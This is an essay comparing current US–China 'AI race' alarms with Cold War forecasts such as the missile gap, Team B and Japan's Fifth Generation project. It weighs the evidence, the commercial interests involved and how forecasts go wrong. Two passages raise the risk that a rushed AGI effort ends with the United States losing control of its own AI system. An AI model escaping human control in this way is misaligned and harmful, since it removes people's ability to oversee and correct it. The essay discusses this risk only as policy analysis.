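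DeepSeek's R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could build a strong model with less computing power than American investors had assumed, but it gave little support to any particular policy. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and the public in the United States and China discussed it. DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia weakened so that it could legally sell them in China. A House committee treated the model's success as a sign that the export controls were leaking, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, treated it as proof that controls could not hold China back. Liu and Widder argue that people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. That does happen, but companies in the two countries also compete for customers and would do so whatever officials called it.

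Some commentators rejected the phrase "Sputnik moment". Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, attributed it to a "Cold War mentality", although Xinhua had celebrated DeepSeek's R1 for putting China in the lead. Critics of the alarm prefer a comparison with the missile gap. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear China will win if American companies slow down have misread Beijing's capabilities.

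### What anyone can see, and when the danger comes

In 1957 no American had seen a Soviet ICBM, but testers can now download many of the best Chinese models. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. But when DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged that it was some months behind the best American models, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*.

The uncertainty of 1957 remains for anything testers cannot download, such as unreleased models and secret state projects. Government and independent testers publish their own results, so Singh (2026) goes too far in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* by saying that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning. Singh concludes that the figures come from people who profit from them, and some widely quoted ones do come from companies. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI,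 and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K3 is shorter, at four or five months, so an interested party does not always exaggerate the rival's progress.

Measurements of AI also go out of date faster. Rampell points out that replacing an exploded rocket takes about a year, while anyone can copy software immediately. American analysts had several years to notice that the Soviet Union had not built the expected missile bases, but a better training method could, within months, change what existing data centres produce.

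The Gaither panel gave a date, 1959, and the danger it warned of depended on a number of missiles that somebody could eventually count. The AI commissions have been vaguer, partly because nobody has agreed how much better a country's AI must be for the difference to be decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Until those questions are answered, a commission can keep postponing the danger without being proved wrong.

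People who want to move fast on AI say that a lead could be permanent this time. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that the United States could always have closed a missile gap by building more missiles, but that a country behind in AI may never catch up once AI systems are improving themselves. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons.

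Thiessen makes the missile gap sound milder than it seemed at the time. No amount of production would have helped once Soviet missiles had destroyed the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground. The alarms about missiles and AI therefore both warn of an irreversible loss, which makes waiting for better evidence look reckless. But the Gaither panel knew how a missile could destroy a parked bomber, whereas the warning about a permanent lead in AI depends on a much less certain forecast about automated research.

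### Who gains, and what the rival wants

The air force, the missile contractors and the Democrats all stood to gain from claims of a missile gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar list for AI. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

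Business interests are more divided now than this suggests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and has called the export controls misguided, and it lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day when investors took fright at DeepSeek's R1 model. The main change since the 1950s is in what companies want from the government. Convair wanted missile orders, while AI companies want contracts and, in several cases, fewer rules. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. The air force could retire missiles it did not need, but if a false alarm defeats a safety law, the public goes without its protection until the mistake is corrected.

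The two alarms are very alike in their treatment of the rival's aims, which both the Gaither panel and the USCC assumed rather than demonstrated. The USCC had better evidence available, though, and more has appeared since. Transformer reports that China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and that the government has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body. China could still change its policy, and its published plans may leave out the most important part.

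An alarm can also change the rival's aims. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* observes that Chinese leaders are listening when Americans say that whoever comes second will lose forever. Transformer reports that after the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

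The closest modern match for the Gaither panel's fear of a disarming attack may be in China. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help find and strike China's missiles. If Chinese leaders share this fear, they may respond as the Gaither panel advised, with more missiles and a quicker alert. American analysts could then mistake a defensive reaction for a bid for superiority.

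### Who owns it, and whom it endangers

Private companies built the American missiles too, but the government was the only customer and decided how many to buy. Eisenhower could refuse 470 ICBMs, and Khrushchev could stop at four launchers. No president could end AI development by cancelling an order, because private money pays for most of it. Even if Washington decided that the Chinese threat was imaginary, American companies would still have almost every reason to continue. The alarm therefore affects whether anyone builds powerful AI less than it affects export controls, safety rules and how much companies share with rivals. If governments took control of the laboratories, the situation would be much more like 1957.

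Nuclear missiles endangered their owners as well as their targets. One killed Marshal Nedelin on the launch pad, and a vulnerable missile force might have tempted an enemy to strike first. But a missile does not pursue goals, and building a thousand more does not make each one harder to control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

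A false alarm about AI could do a different kind of harm from a false alarm about missiles. If Eisenhower had bought everything the Gaither panel wanted, he would have wasted a great deal of money and perhaps provoked Moscow. If the United States rushes to build AGI because of a Chinese project that does not exist, it could lose control of its own system. Readers who think such a loss of control very unlikely will find the two cases more alike.

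### Five other alarms

The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which Nitze's team drafted in 1950, warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack "swiftly and with stealth". American intelligence expected the Soviets to have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of that year. The paper assumed that about half would reach their targets and that 100 bombs would seriously damage the United States. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 in 1954 and 200 in 1955, so the forecast of the stockpile was close. No attack came, and few Soviet bombers could have reached the United States and returned. But North Korea invaded the South within three months of the paper's completion, which made its broader warning about communist aggression look right. President Truman then approved the paper and tripled the defence budget, according to *America's Cold Warrior*.

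In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, whose work had shaped the Gaither Report, accused the intelligence agencies of underestimating Soviet missile deployments. He had a good case, because after the missile gap the agencies had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet ICBMs. In 1976 the CIA let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, reassess the same secret evidence. The panel on Soviet aims, which Nitze advised, expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. The panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might be in service. By 1983 the CIA had concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976, the year Team B described a Soviet drive for superiority.

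In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, at a cost of about $400 million. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take over the computer industry. Feigenbaum had helped to found two AI companies. The Pentagon's research agency started its own programme and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The Japanese built working machines, but ordinary computers improved faster and few customers wanted the Japanese ones. The American programme also missed its main goals for machine intelligence. Japanese companies did overtake American ones in memory chips during those years, so the fear of Japanese competition was justified in that industry, though not in computers. Of the earlier alarms, this one is the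 closest in subject to the present alarm about AI, and both began with a government's published plan.

In 1998, a commission under the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld concluded that North Korea and Iran could each threaten the United States with long-range missiles within about five years of deciding to do so. Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which seemed to confirm the warning. But North Korea did not test an ICBM successfully until 2017, and Iran had not tested one 25 years after the report. The forecast was almost impossible to disprove because it described what these countries could do after a decision that nobody could observe. Thielmann notes for the Arms Control Association that intelligence agencies, in their own estimate a year later, separated what countries "could" do from what they would "most likely" do, but still put the worst case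 first.

The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb even though the fear of a German one was mistaken. Germany had decided by the summer of 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. A false alarm about a rival therefore doesn't show that the technology is hype. But the example weakens the case for a crash programme just as much, because the Americans used the bomb on Japan, not Germany, and their monopoly lasted only four years. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that coming second with nuclear weapons made much difference during the cold war. If AI is like the bomb, the USCC could be right about how much AGI would matter even if it is wrong about China.

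### Did the warnings fail, or did they work?

These cases don't show how often such warnings are wrong, because historians remember the spectacular failures. Thielmann chose his examples to illustrate a pattern of exaggeration, but someone else could choose examples of underestimation. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test came the following month. A fairer sample would include routine forecasts as well as famous ones. A 1979 review of American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1970s came closer to this and found a mixed record. The estimates were generally right about when missiles with several warheads would appear, but underestimated how fast the missiles' accuracy would improve.

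The five cases are more useful for showing how forecasts go wrong. The Rumsfeld Commission and the estimators of 1957 both described what a rival could do in a way that sounded like a prediction of what it would do. Team B explained away missing evidence, as did the analysts searching for Soviet missile bases. A reader can look for these mistakes in a new report without knowing how common they are.

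A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Engineers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, companies and governments repaired them, and little happened. This defense would fit the missile forecast only if American action had reduced the number of Soviet missiles. Putting bombers on quicker alert might have discouraged an attack, but it could not have stopped the Soviet Union from building missiles. The Soviets limited the number of their first ICBMs because of the missiles' cost and design, and they built more ICBMs after Kennedy's build-up.

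Perhaps Soviet leaders saw that SAC's alert would make a surprise attack useless and saved their money. But by July 1958 the air force planned to have only 150 bombers on alert, and neither Stoertz nor Naftali cites the alert as the reason for the Soviet decision. Nitze could argue more convincingly that American preparation prevented the attack NSC 68 had warned of for 1954, since the United States had rearmed on a huge scale by then. Even so, nobody knows whether Stalin or his successors would have attacked a weaker America.

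The argument that a warning helped prevent what it predicted fits AI better than it fits 1957, because American policy can directly limit what China builds. In 2021 the NSCAI asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of both that equipment and advanced chips. If China has not taken the lead by 2031, the NSCAI's members can credit those controls, but nobody will know how China would have done without them. The controls may have slowed China and also, as Xinhua has argued, pushed Chinese companies to innovate on their own.
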